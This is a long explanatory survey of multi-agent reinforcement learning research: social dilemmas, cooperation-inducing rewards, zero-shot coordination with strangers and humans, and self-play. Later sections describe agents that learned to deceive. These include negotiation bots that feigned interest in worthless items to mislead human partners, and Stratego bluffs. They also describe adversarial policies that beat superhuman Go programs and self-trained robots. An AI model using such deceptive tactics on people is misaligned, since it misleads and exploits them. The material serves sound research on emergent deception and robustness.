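*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced two simulated worlds. In one, Gathering, two players collect apples worth one point each, and every apple grows back after a fixed delay. The players can also fire a beam, and two hits remove a player from the game for a set number of steps. Firing earns no points, so its only benefit is time alone with the apples. The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a removed player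 stayed away. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often where apples were scarce or removed players stayed away longer.

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches the prey, every wolf within a certain radius earns a reward, and the reward is larger if both are there. Joint captures became more common as the researchers increased the radius or the bonus for hunting together. Sometimes the wolves met first and then hunted as a pair, and sometimes one found the prey and waited beside it for the other.

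No single action in these worlds counts as cooperation. Standing still next to the prey is cooperative if a partner is on its way, but otherwise wastes time. Leibo and colleagues therefore classified whole policies as cooperating or defecting, using a measure of behaviour such as how often a policy fires while both players are present. Such measures vary by degree, so the researchers had to choose cut-offs.

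They then asked whether the choice between the two kinds of policy is a social dilemma. Let R be what each player earns when both cooperate, P what each earns when both defect, T what a defector earns against a cooperator, and S what that cooperator earns. A sequential social dilemma is a Markov game in which

- R > P and R > S, so mutual cooperation beats both mutual defection and being exploited;
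- 2R > T + S, so steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other;
- T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), so there is some reason to defect.

To estimate the four payoffs in Gathering, the researchers used agents trained in worlds of plenty as cooperators and agents trained in harsh worlds as defectors, played them against each other in every combination, and averaged the scores. Most of the dilemmas they found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. Fear that the partner will defect plays a part in these, because two players who both fire take turns removing each other, and each gets some time alone with the apples. A player who never fires gets no such time. Wolfpack produced prisoner's dilemmas, games of chicken and stag hunts. In a stag hunt, the only reason to defect is fear that the partner will.

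The two worlds can therefore have the same kind of payoff table, but larger neural networks had opposite effects on cooperation. Agents with more hidden units were more aggressive in Gathering and hunted together more often in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues argue that larger networks are better at learning the harder behaviour. Hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and hunting as a pair takes more skill than hunting alone. This explanation fits both results, although the comparison covered only two network sizes. If the explanation is right, we can't predict from the payoffs alone whether more capable agents will cooperate more.

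More patient agents (those with a higher discount factor) defected more in both of these worlds, whereas patience helps to sustain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In Gathering, they probably did so because firing takes time now but brings more reward later, once the rival has gone.

### Twelve agents and a shared orchard

Larger groups face a different problem, since one agent's restraint may only leave more for the rest. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues studied this in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017). Agents again earn a point per apple, but here apples grow back only near other apples. At each step, an empty spot has a 1% chance of regrowing its apple if one or two apples remain nearby, 5% if three or four remain, and 10% if more do. If none remain, nothing grows there until the game resets after about 1,000 steps.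 Agents can tag one another with a beam that removes its target for 25 steps but doesn't directly change anyone's score.

A single agent on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. A group went through three phases:

1. For about 900 games, the agents became better at finding apples and stopped tagging, since it brought them nothing. Apples remained plentiful.
2. The agents then became so efficient that they stripped the map about halfway through each game. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples as they had at the start of training, when they were moving at random.
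3. From about game 1,500, agents discovered that tagging a rival left more of the scarce apples for themselves. Tagging spread, the apples recovered, and the group's total harvest rose slightly above its original level.

The recovery happened because tagging kept some of the agents out of play at any moment, and the orchard could support the smaller number still harvesting. The agents did not restrain their harvesting. When the researchers disabled tagging, the agents often used up the apples before the end of the game. Perolat and colleagues also compared policies that tag with policies that don't. Late in training, an agent earned more by tagging no matter how many of the others did, so the equilibrium was for everyone to tag. The group would have earned the most with seven non-taggers.

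When only one of the twelve agents could tag, it drove the others out of part of the map and harvested that part sustainably, while the others exhausted most of the rest. When all could tag, how equally the apples were divided depended on the map's walls. On maps whose regions had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard one took a large share of the apples for a long time. If one region was also more fertile, the other agents never caught up. Results were more equal on maps whose regions had several entrances and on maps without walls.

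Perolat and colleagues tracked equality, sustainability and "peace" (the average number of agents not in time-out) as well as the total harvest. In the third phase, peace fell steadily as the harvest recovered, so someone who looked only at the harvest would have seen a success and missed the decline.

### Envy and guilt

Several groups have tried to produce cooperation by adding a term to each agent's reward. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took theirs from an economic model of why people reject unfair divisions. If N agents have recent earnings e₁ to e_N, with older rewards counting for less, agent i receives

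rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0),

where rᵢ is its ordinary reward and the sums run over the other agents. The α term is a penalty for earning less than others, a crude form of envy. The β term is a penalty for earning more, a crude form of guilt. The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. In a group of five, an envious agent that trails each of the others by one point then loses 5 points per step, while a guilty agent that leads each of them by one point loses 0.05.

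They tested groups of five in two worlds that later researchers have used widely. Harvest resembles the orchard above. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from a body of water, which earns that agent nothing. In both worlds, an agent can give up one point to make another agent lose 50. Agents without the extra terms failed to reach good outcomes in either world.

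Guilt led agents to cooperate in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned while the rest harvested. Cleaning is the quickest way for a guilty agent to reduce its penalty, because it produces apples for the others. But most of the group had to be guilty, because selfish agents can easily exploit guilty ones. Envy didn't help in Cleanup, because a fine discourages an idle agent but doesn't make cleaning more attractive. It worked much better in Harvest, where one envious agent among five was enough. That agent fined the others when they overharvested, so the apples lasted, but the fines took up much of the group's gains.

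Overharvesting already reduces an agent's future supply of apples, but Hughes and colleagues argue that naive learners have trouble connecting an action with a loss that arrives much later, and that the penalties help by providing an earlier signal. To test this, they delayed the envy or guilt penalty, and its benefit disappeared.

### A reward for influencing others

An agent can't feel envy or guilt in this sense unless it can see what everyone else earns. The method that Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* avoids this by rewarding an agent for changing what others do. To score an action of agent k, the method compares the probabilities of agent j's possible responses with what they would have been on average if k had acted differently:

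influence of k = Σⱼ D[ p(aⱼ | aₖ) ‖ p(aⱼ) ].

Here aₖ and aⱼ are the two agents' actions, and D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. D is zero if j would have behaved the same way regardless of k's action. In the first version, the training program read these probabilities directly from j's policy. In a later version, each agent learned to predict the others' actions and used its predictions to estimate its own influence, so it only needed to observe what the others did.

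The formula rewards influence whether or not it helps the other agent. In a simple test, one agent could open a box in which another was trapped or ignore it and eat apples. Ordinary agents never opened the box, while an agent with the influence reward opened it in 88% of games, since freeing the other agent changes its behaviour a great deal. In Cleanup, one influencer learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so agents further away could tell from its movements whether any apples had grown.

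The table gives the final collective reward for groups of five.

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learners | 89 | 485 |
| Envy or guilt (Hughes and colleagues) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated from the agent's own predictions | 392 | 588 |

Every influence method beat the ordinary learners, but none beat the envy and guilt method in both worlds. Jaques and colleagues compared the methods using the best settings they found for each, so the figures probably overstate what a first attempt would achieve. They left out Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because having one fewer harvester raised the group's total. The same effect made tagging look productive in the orchard.

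Jaques and colleagues also tried the more obvious approach of rewarding agents for what the others earned. Collective reward rose in both worlds, but in every Cleanup run where it exceeded 20, at least one agent's individual reward was zero or negative.

### Sanctions that agents learn from one another

Human groups often use shared rules about what deserves punishment to keep people from free-riding. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let agents develop such rules. Each agent can punish others nearby by zapping them, and every agent receives a record of who had the chance to zap whom, what they saw and what they did. Each agent uses this record to train a classifier network to predict whether the group would punish the behaviour in view. The agent gets a bonus for zapping when the classifier predicts punishment and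 a penalty for zapping when it doesn't. In the main experiments, the penalty is twice as large as the bonus.

One of the two test worlds has red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of the map it covers, so everyone benefits if the group agrees on one colour. Half the agents get double reward from red berries and the other half get it from green, and all would rather eat than plant. An agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted and tends to turn grey after eating, which makes free-riders easy to spot.

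Over 20 training runs, agents with the classifier earned more than ordinary learners, even after subtracting the penalties for being zapped, and on average one colour came to cover more than half the map. Both groups zapped about equally often, so the improvement must have come from differences in whom they zapped. Agents with the classifier were more likely to punish free-riders and those who planted the wrong colour.

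In some runs, the group settled on blue, which nobody preferred. If agents happened to plant blue early on and punished those who didn't, the classifiers learned that pattern and the bonus reinforced it. The method makes a group more likely to have a norm, but doesn't make that norm likely to be the best one. The designers also had to stop training the classifiers after a fixed time. When they let the classifiers keep learning in the other world, a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, earnings rose quickly and then fell. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that once punishment has eliminated a behaviour, the classifier gets no more examples of it and may stop classifying it as forbidden.

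### Is cooperation emergent if the designer changed the reward?

Cooperation among agents that receive the group's total reward is hardly emergent, since the designers rewarded it almost directly. Hughes and colleagues similarly decline to use joint reward as a comparison, because doing so would assume the altruism they want to explain.

The other additions are harder to classify. The guilt penalty encourages agents to keep earnings equal, but nothing in it refers to waste or assigns two agents to clean while three harvest. The influence reward isn't defined in terms of apples or signals, though signalling is one of the few ways to influence an agent that can't see the orchard. Vinitsky and colleagues directly rewarded agents for punishing in line with the group, so the conformity wasn't emergent, but the choice of red, green or blue was. Identifying which part of the behaviour the designer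 rewarded is more informative than calling the whole result emergent or not.

Whether anyone would give an agent the altered reward matters more for prediction. One laboratory can train five guilty agents, but guilt would be unlikely to survive if five competing firms each chose their own agent's reward, because each would do better by deploying a selfish agent among four guilty ones. Hughes and colleagues left open whether evolution among learning agents could produce such preferences. The learning-aware agents of the previous section avoid this problem because they came to cooperate while pursuing only their own reward, though mostly in much simpler games.

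The additions also require information that competitors may not share. Envy and guilt depend on knowing everyone's earnings, and learned sanctioning depends on a public record of punishments. Vinitsky and colleagues defend the second requirement with the example of traffic, where drivers can't broadcast how satisfied they are but can honk at a self-driving car, which can honk back. The designer also has to set the size of each bonus relative to the ordinary reward, and a bonus that works at one level of reward may be too small at another. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) is one example of ongoing work on this problem.

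### Free messages in negotiation

Except in one of the influence experiments, the agents described so far could not talk. Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, tested which agents would learn to use messages that have no direct effect on rewards and commit nobody to anything, which economists call cheap talk. Two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and each is shown only its own values for the items. They take turns either accepting the other's last proposal or making a new one. If they run out of turns, both get nothing. The researchers varied the number of turns at random between 4 and 10, because with a fixed limit of 10 one agent could wait until the end and make a lopsided offer that the other had to accept.

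In different conditions, the agents could exchange strings of meaningless symbols, see each other's proposals, do both, or do neither. The experiments also compared self-interested agents with prosocial ones, which received the sum of both agents' rewards. The results below are shares of the highest possible joint reward.

| Agents | No channel | Free messages | Proposals and messages |
|---|---|---|---|
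| Self-interested | 77% | 75% | 87% |
| Prosocial | 95% | 99% | 92% |

Self-interested agents negotiating over how to divide a set of items ignored each other's non-binding messages. They mostly repeated a single symbol and demanded every item, whatever the other agent sent. When they could see each other's proposals, they bargained, starting with high demands and then conceding. Unlike the messages, a proposal determined the division if the other agent accepted it.

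Prosocial agents developed a simple code in which the agent that moved second described what it valued, and the first used this to work out the best division. A separate network could recover the second agent's values from the messages with 81% accuracy, compared with 26% for the first agent's values and about 20% by guessing. Communication raised the reward only from 95% to 99%, because prosocial agents do well even without communicating, for example if one takes everything it has any use for.

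Cao and colleagues cite a result from economic theory that messages of this kind carry less information as interests diverge, and eventually none. They also suspect it mattered that their agents had no memory of earlier negotiations, so lying had no later consequences. This fits the influence experiments, in which agents with partly conflicting interests met repeatedly, and those given a bonus for influential messages learned to send informative ones. Jaques and colleagues found that the agents most influenced by messages also earned the most, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. But these correlations compare runs with different training settings, and good settings may have made agents both more responsive to messages and better at harvesting.

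In another experiment, one prosocial agent negotiated with a community that included five other prosocial agents. It came to use symbols differently with each partner the researchers compared. How often each combination of symbols was used was only weakly correlated between pairs, with correlations from −0.23 to 0.27.

### Partners who have never met

Private codes of this kind are a general problem with training agents together. In a made-up example, two players in separate rooms each press one of five buttons. They score 10 if both press the same coloured button (red, blue, green or yellow), 8 if both press the grey one, and nothing if they press different buttons. A pair trained by self-play will probably settle on a colour and score 10. A second pair, trained separately, is equally likely to settle on any of the four colours. If the pairs swap partners, the new partners match one time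 in four and average 2.5.

The card game Hanabi poses the same problem on a larger scale. Players work together to build five stacks of cards, one per colour, for a maximum of 25 points. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own and has to rely on hints about colour or rank. Self-play agents can reach superhuman scores with their training partners, but *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) explains that they do so partly through private conventions. For instance, the hint "blue" might come to mean "play your leftmost card", which a new partner could misread as information about colour alone.

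Hu and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, changed self-play so that agents can't rely on arbitrary choices. In Hanabi, the training program randomly relabels the colours for one of the two players at the start of every game. With the buttons, the same relabelling would make a pair that had settled on red match only a quarter of the time, while the grey button would still be worth 8. Both agents would learn to press grey, as would agents from any other run. They would score 2 points less with their usual partner but 5.5 more, on average, with a stranger.

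*K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that Other-Play agents tend to hint at the rank of a playable card, and that their partners often play the card without knowing its colour. This convention works between separately trained agents because relabelling colours leaves ranks unchanged. Hu and colleagues report that their agents can also play with people. However, the designer must specify which features of the game are interchangeable, and two players can still have incompatible habits for other reasons. For example, a player who usually hints at colour would confuse one who expects hints about rank.

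In many applications, the unfamiliar partners that matter most are people. Carroll, Shah and Ho tested agents with them in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), using a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup, fetch a dish and serve, all in a kitchen where they can easily block each other. Self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves, but they did significantly worse with a program that imitated human play than agents trained to work with that program. The pattern was the same with real people, but weaker. Carroll and colleagues think the better agents had an advantage mainly because they adapted to what their partner was doing, while self-play agents played as if their partner would act like them.

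Their approach needs data on human play. In 2021, Strouse and colleagues proposed an alternative that doesn't, called Fictitious Co-Play. It first trains a varied pool of partners by self-play, keeping earlier, less skilled versions of them, and then trains a new agent to work with the whole pool. The agent can't depend on any one partner's habits, but it is prepared only for the kinds of partner in the pool. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a human partner who wanted to make tomato soup in a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes. The Fictitious Co-Play agent, whose training partners had all pursued the most profitable recipes, kept adding onions and ruined the soup.

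A pool of training partners can also be varied on purpose. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played Overcooked with four different agents in a kitchen built around a ring-shaped corridor. Only the agent trained on a deliberately diverse set of conventions scored higher than the 3.25 that people averaged with an expert human partner. The evidence for that difference is fairly weak (p = 0.045) and comes from one kitchen. Of 5,000 situations from the agent's games with people, fewer than half clearly matched any single convention from its training, so its success doesn't seem to come from having found the one convention that people use. *CooT* (2025) instead uses a model that adapts in context to a new partner, based on the record of their play.

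An agent that fails to cooperate with a stranger mostly wastes effort in a purely cooperative game, but in a mixed-motive game the stranger may also take advantage of it. Melting Pot, a suite of test worlds that DeepMind researchers released in 2021, covers both cases. Developers train agents in a world however they like. The test then places copies of those agents among unfamiliar ones trained in advance, and counts only the rewards of the agents under test. These agents are either the majority, and have to cope with a few newcomers, or the newcomers, and have to fit in with a group that has its own habits. Researchers have since tested LLM agents in some of these worlds, and newer suites such as *SocialJax* (2025) also evaluate agents in sequential social dilemmas.

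Most of the results on envy, guilt, influence and sanctions come from groups whose members trained together. Vinitsky and colleagues used Melting Pot's worlds, but they too measured how well agents did with the partners they had trained with. If an agent from a group that had settled on red berries joined a group that had settled on green, it would presumably start by punishing everyone.

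## Tactics and deception that emerged from self-play, and their weaknesses

An agent that trains against an improving opponent gets a harder task each time the opponent learns something. TD-Gammon learned backgammon this way. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go the same way, starting from the rules and random play. Its neural network estimates which moves are promising in a given position and who will win. Before each move, a search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. Training then teaches the network to predict the result of the search and the eventual winner, which makes later searches stronger.

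### Hide-and-seek

Competition can also lead agents to use objects that nobody rewarded them for touching. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can grab an object or lock it in place, and only the team that locked it can unlock it. The seekers can't move for the first 40% of each game. After that, the hiders earn a point at each step if they are all out of sight and lose a point if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite reward. Over hundreds of millions of games, the teams went through six stages:

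1. The seekers chased and the hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them.
3. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to push a ramp up to the shelter and jump in.
4. Some 10 million games after that, the hiders began dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before the seekers could move.
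5. After 380 million games in total, the seekers were taking a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto it and riding it to the shelter.
6. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built.

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. The fifth depends on a quirk of the simulation that lets agents push themselves along without touching the ground, so an agent that stands on a box and grips it takes the box with it. In other cases, hiders left the arena, shielding themselves with boxes. The learning algorithm receives only the reward, so it can't distinguish a clever tactic from a flaw in the physics.

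With the standard settings, agents needed 132 million games and 34 hours of training to reach the fourth stage. Runs that used a quarter as much data or less for each update never reached it. Agents also went through fewer stages when the layout of the arena varied less. The skills they learned were fairly specific to the game. Baker and colleagues retrained the agents on five new tasks with the same kinds of object. On only three of the tasks, the agents did better than both networks that started with random weights and networks that had been trained to explore. On a task that required building a shelter, they learned slightly more slowly than a network that started with random weights, even though they had built shelters in millions of games.

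### The AlphaStar league

Each new stage of hide-and-seek countered the one before it, but competition can also return to earlier strategies. In the strategy game StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, seeing only the parts of the map near their own units. An early attack can beat a player who invests in the economy, a solid defence can beat the early attack, and investing in the economy can beat the solid defence. An agent that trains only against its current self may cycle through these strategies and forget how to counter earlier ones.

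DeepMind's AlphaStar trained in a league to avoid this, and in 2019 it reached Grandmaster level, above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. Its main agents started from a network trained to imitate human games. They then played against themselves and earlier members of the league, more often against those they found hard to beat.

Training against past versions wasn't enough, because all of them had trained to do well in general. Suppose a surprise attack beats the main agent 80% of the time but wins only 10% of its games against each of nine other opponents. An agent that uses it wins 17% of its games across all ten, so an agent rewarded for its average result will drop it. The main agent then never faces the attack in training, so it never learns to stop it, although a human opponent might well try it.

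The league therefore included exploiters, some of which trained only against the current main agents while others looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. The first kind could use the surprise attack because their results against other opponents didn't matter. Frozen copies of the exploiters then joined the league, and the main agents had to learn to beat them. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) traces the method to policy-space response oracles (PSRO), an algorithm that repeatedly trains a best response to a mixture of existing policies and adds it to the population.

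### Why equilibrium play includes bluffing

When players have private information, an agent may have to mislead its opponent to play well. A simplified round of poker shows why. There is 1 chip in the pot. Player A is equally likely to have a hand that is certain to win or one that is certain to lose, and player B can't tell which. A can bet 1 chip or check. If A checks, the better hand takes the pot. If A bets, B can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the bet. If B calls, the better hand takes all 3 chips.

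A should always bet with a winning hand. Let f be the fraction of A's bets that are bluffs, meaning bets with a losing hand. When B calls, it gains 2 chips against a bluff (the pot and A's bet) and loses 1 against a winning hand. Its average gain from calling is

2f − (1 − f) = 3f − 1.

Folding gains nothing, so B should always call if more than a third of the bets are bluffs and always fold if fewer are. At exactly one third, B can't gain by changing what it does.

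Now let c be the probability that B calls. A bluff wins the 1 chip in the pot if B folds and loses 1 chip if B calls, so its average gain is

(1 − c) − c = 1 − 2c.

A should bet with every losing hand if B calls less than half the time, and never bluff if B calls more often than that. In equilibrium, B calls half of A's bets, and a third of those bets are bluffs. Since A has equal numbers of winning and losing hands, it reaches this ratio by betting with every winning hand and half of the losing ones.

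The table compares this policy with two simpler ones, assuming that B makes its best response.

| A's policy | B's best response | A's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Never bluff | Always fold | 0.50 |
| Bluff with every losing hand | Always call | 0.50 |
| Bluff with half the losing hands | Calling and folding are equally good | 0.75 |

In equilibrium, a bluff earns nothing on average. Bluffing still helps A because B has to call some bets to keep A from bluffing more, and those calls raise A's average winnings from a winning hand from 1 chip to 1.5. Larger bets allow more bluffing. By the same reasoning, if A bets b chips, b/(1 + 2b) of its bets are bluffs and B calls with probability 1/(1 + b). With a bet three times the pot, three bets in seven are bluffs and B calls a quarter of the time.

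### Poker and Stratego

Full-size poker has far too many situations to solve in this way. The main method for approximating an equilibrium is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which tracks regret separately at every decision point. Perolat and colleagues note that reducing regret at every decision point also reduces it for the whole game, so the average policy approaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. CFR learns through self-play, but it isn't reinforcement learning in the narrow sense because it uses the rules to work out what other actions would have earned.

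Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, used CFR to solve a simplified version of no-limit Texas hold'em in advance, then worked out more detailed solutions during play. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals and won by a large margin. It bluffed regularly and sometimes bet several times the pot, much more than professionals usually bet. In 2019 its successor, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player poker, where the minimax guarantee doesn't apply.

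Stratego has much more hidden information than Texas hold'em. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. Players can see where their opponent's pieces are, but not their ranks. When two pieces meet, both players see their ranks, and the weaker piece leaves the board. The strongest piece is the 10, but the Spy captures it if the Spy attacks. There are about 10⁶⁶ possible pairs of starting arrangements, while each player in Texas hold'em has one of about a thousand possible two-card hands.

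DeepNash, the program that Perolat and colleagues built for Stratego, learned entirely through self-play. Its algorithm is designed to stop policies from cycling around an equilibrium. It changes player i's reward for an action to

r − η log[ πᵢ(aᵢ) / ρᵢ(aᵢ) ] + η log[ πⱼ(aⱼ) / ρⱼ(aⱼ) ].

Here r is the ordinary reward, π is each player's current policy, ρ is a reference policy, and η sets the strength of the adjustment. A player's reward falls when it chooses an action more often than its reference policy does, and rises when its opponent does the same. The adjustment makes learning settle instead of cycling, but at a compromise between the equilibrium and the reference. That compromise becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. In matching pennies, for example, two players whose reference policies both showed heads 99.9% of the time first settled at showing heads 89.6% and 26.3%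 of the time. Further rounds bring them closer to equilibrium.

DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong human players on the Gravon website in April 2022, which put it third in both the yearly and all-time rankings. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight other Stratego programs. These results show that it was strong, but not that it had reached an equilibrium. The convergence proof covers only an idealised version of the algorithm, and checking this directly by computing a best response to DeepNash would take far too long.

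Several of DeepNash's matches included moves that look like deliberate deception. In one, it chased an opponent's 8 with an unrevealed Scout, a weak piece numbered 2, as if the Scout were the 10. The opponent attacked the Scout with the Spy and lost it. In another match, DeepNash moved its hidden 10 in a way that suggested a weaker piece, and the opponent attacked it with an 8. In a third, it brought a Scout close to the opponent's 10, as a player would with a Spy, and captured a 5 within a few moves. DeepNash also passed up captures that would have revealed a valuable piece. In one position, it could have taken a 6 with its 9, but its policy gave that move zero probability.

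These are selected examples, so they don't show how often DeepNash bluffed or how much it gained from bluffing. Perolat and colleagues also inferred the opponents' beliefs from their moves, and say they use words such as "deception" for convenience, as a human observer would.

Later programs have needed fewer resources. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) introduces Ataraxos, a Stratego system that cost a few thousand dollars to train. It combines self-play with search and a separate network that estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for a strategy game with hidden armies, using ordinary policy-gradient self-play for seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to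 18. A running average of its network's weights consistently played better than the latest weights. This resembles the advantage of average policies over current ones in zero-sum theory, although averaging weights isn't the same as averaging policies.

### Bots that negotiated in English

Game-trained agents had also learned to mislead people in conversation before large language models existed. For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues collected 5,808 negotiations between people who had to divide a set of books, hats and balls. Each person saw only their own values for the items, which added up to 10 points, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate these conversations. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily.

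Two methods improved the agent. The first was reinforcement learning, in which the agent negotiated with a fixed copy of the imitating network and received its own score as a reward. The second was a form of planning. Before each message, the agent generated ten candidates, simulated five ways the conversation could continue after each, and sent the candidate with the highest average score.

| Agent | Agent's score against people | People's score | Agreements reached |
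|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With planning | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

The agent with both improvements earned more than its human partners, but slightly less than the agent that only imitated people, because many negotiations failed. When it reached a deal, it averaged 8.0 points. It had learned to repeat the same demand, which worked against the fixed network but made people walk away. It also sometimes began a message with "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, perhaps because people in the training data rarely kept negotiating after those words.

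Lewis and colleagues found numerous cases in which an agent showed interest in an item it didn't value and later gave it up as a concession. In one example, an agent and a human negotiated over two hats, four books and a ball. The hats were worth 5 points each to the agent, and the other items were worth nothing to it. The agent first offered the human the ball and asked for everything else. When the human refused, it said it needed the hats and the human could have the rest. The human accepted and scored 6, while the agent scored 10. If the human had known the agent's values, they could have held out for one of the hats and scored 8, leaving the agent with 5.

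Lewis and colleagues wrote that the agents "have learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". That describes the outcome reasonably well, but the role of reinforcement learning is less clear. The agents started by imitating people, who also open negotiations by asking for too much, and the researchers didn't compare how often the different agents used the tactic. They noted that people in the training data were generally honest, so a network that only imitated them would be unlikely to produce a deceptive message, while one that aimed for a high score might choose it.

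The researchers kept the training partner fixed because updating both agents made them drift away from human language. To limit the drift, they also returned to imitation training after every four reinforcement learning updates. The reward depended on the items each agent received and didn't require English, so if both agents could change, they could settle on any string of words that got a deal, just as the partners in the cooperative experiments developed private codes. This is a simpler explanation than the one in press reports that summer, which presented the drift as bots inventing a secret language.

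### Is any of this deception?

The Stratego examples fit the behavioural definition of deception well. An opponent attacked DeepNash's Scout with the Spy, which makes sense only if the opponent thought the Scout was likely to be the 10, and DeepNash gained from the mistake.

Bluffing in equilibrium is less clearly deceptive. In the poker example, player B knows exactly how often A bluffs, and after a bet B correctly believes that A has a winning hand two times in three. A still benefits from B's uncertainty when it bluffs, since B would call if it could see the cards, but B has no false belief about A's policy. Someone who regards deception as a breach of trust might say that poker players who accept this uncertainty aren't deceiving each other.

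None of these results requires an agent to think about its opponent's beliefs. A's equilibrium policy follows from payoffs alone, and CFR can find it by adding up regrets, although John von Neumann, who proved the minimax theorem, described real life as full of bluffing and of asking what an opponent will think one plans to do. DeepNash has no separate component that models its opponent, but its network receives the recent moves and the public information about each side's pieces, so it could have learned to represent what an opponent is likely to believe. To find out, researchers would have to examine the network's internal activity or test it with opponents that interpret the same moves differently.

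The negotiation agent comes closer to planning a deception, because it simulated how a partner would reply before it chose a message. But it predicted words and scores, and may not have represented the partner's beliefs at all. Whether an agent represents its partner's beliefs is also a question for Cicero, which negotiates in the board game Diplomacy and writes more fluent messages.

There is good evidence that these agents deceived in the behavioural sense, but little evidence that they intended to. In a fixed game, a habit of bluffing at the right frequency can work as well as a plan to deceive. The hide-and-seek agents struggled with new tasks, which is a reason to doubt that such habits would carry over to a new game.

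### Robots that lose to an opponent on the ground

An opponent without any of these skills can also exploit a self-play agent. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for at least 680 million steps. They froze each victim and trained a new agent, the adversary, to beat it. This took 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training.

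In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker and cross a finish line. The ordinary blocker, which had trained with the runner, won 47% of the time, while the adversary won 86%. The adversary stayed on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

The researchers then hid the adversary's position from the runner, showing the runner a fixed, normal-looking value instead. The runner now won 99% of its games against the adversary, so the adversary had been winning by affecting what the runner saw. Hiding the position also made the runner worse against the ordinary blocker, which won 78% of games instead of 47%. The adversary had to find the particular positions that disrupted this runner, since blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of the time.

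Results in the other games were more mixed. In sumo wrestling between humanoids, the adversary loses if it falls over, so it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of the three victims toppled over while trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against the other two, the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents. When the wrestlers had simpler, four-legged bodies, the attack mostly failed. Gleave and colleagues suggest that victims are more vulnerable when the adversary controls more of what they observe.

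Training the runner further against the adversary reduced the adversary's win rate in the running game from 87% to about 10%. But when the researchers attacked the retrained runner again, they found a new adversary that won at least as often as the first. The new adversary lay on the ground and tripped the runner, so the retraining had at least forced it to make physical contact.

### An attack on superhuman Go programs

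These robots weren't especially good at their games, so greater skill might have protected them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this with KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which is trained similarly to AlphaZero. In Go, players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and capture a connected group by filling every empty point next to it.

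The attackers couldn't see KataGo's weights, but they could run its network on any position they chose. They trained an adversary in games against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with older, weaker versions and moving to stronger ones as the adversary began to win. AlphaZero's search uses its own network to predict both players' moves, but the adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves.

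The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo had trained with. When the researchers prevented KataGo from passing until it was safe, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

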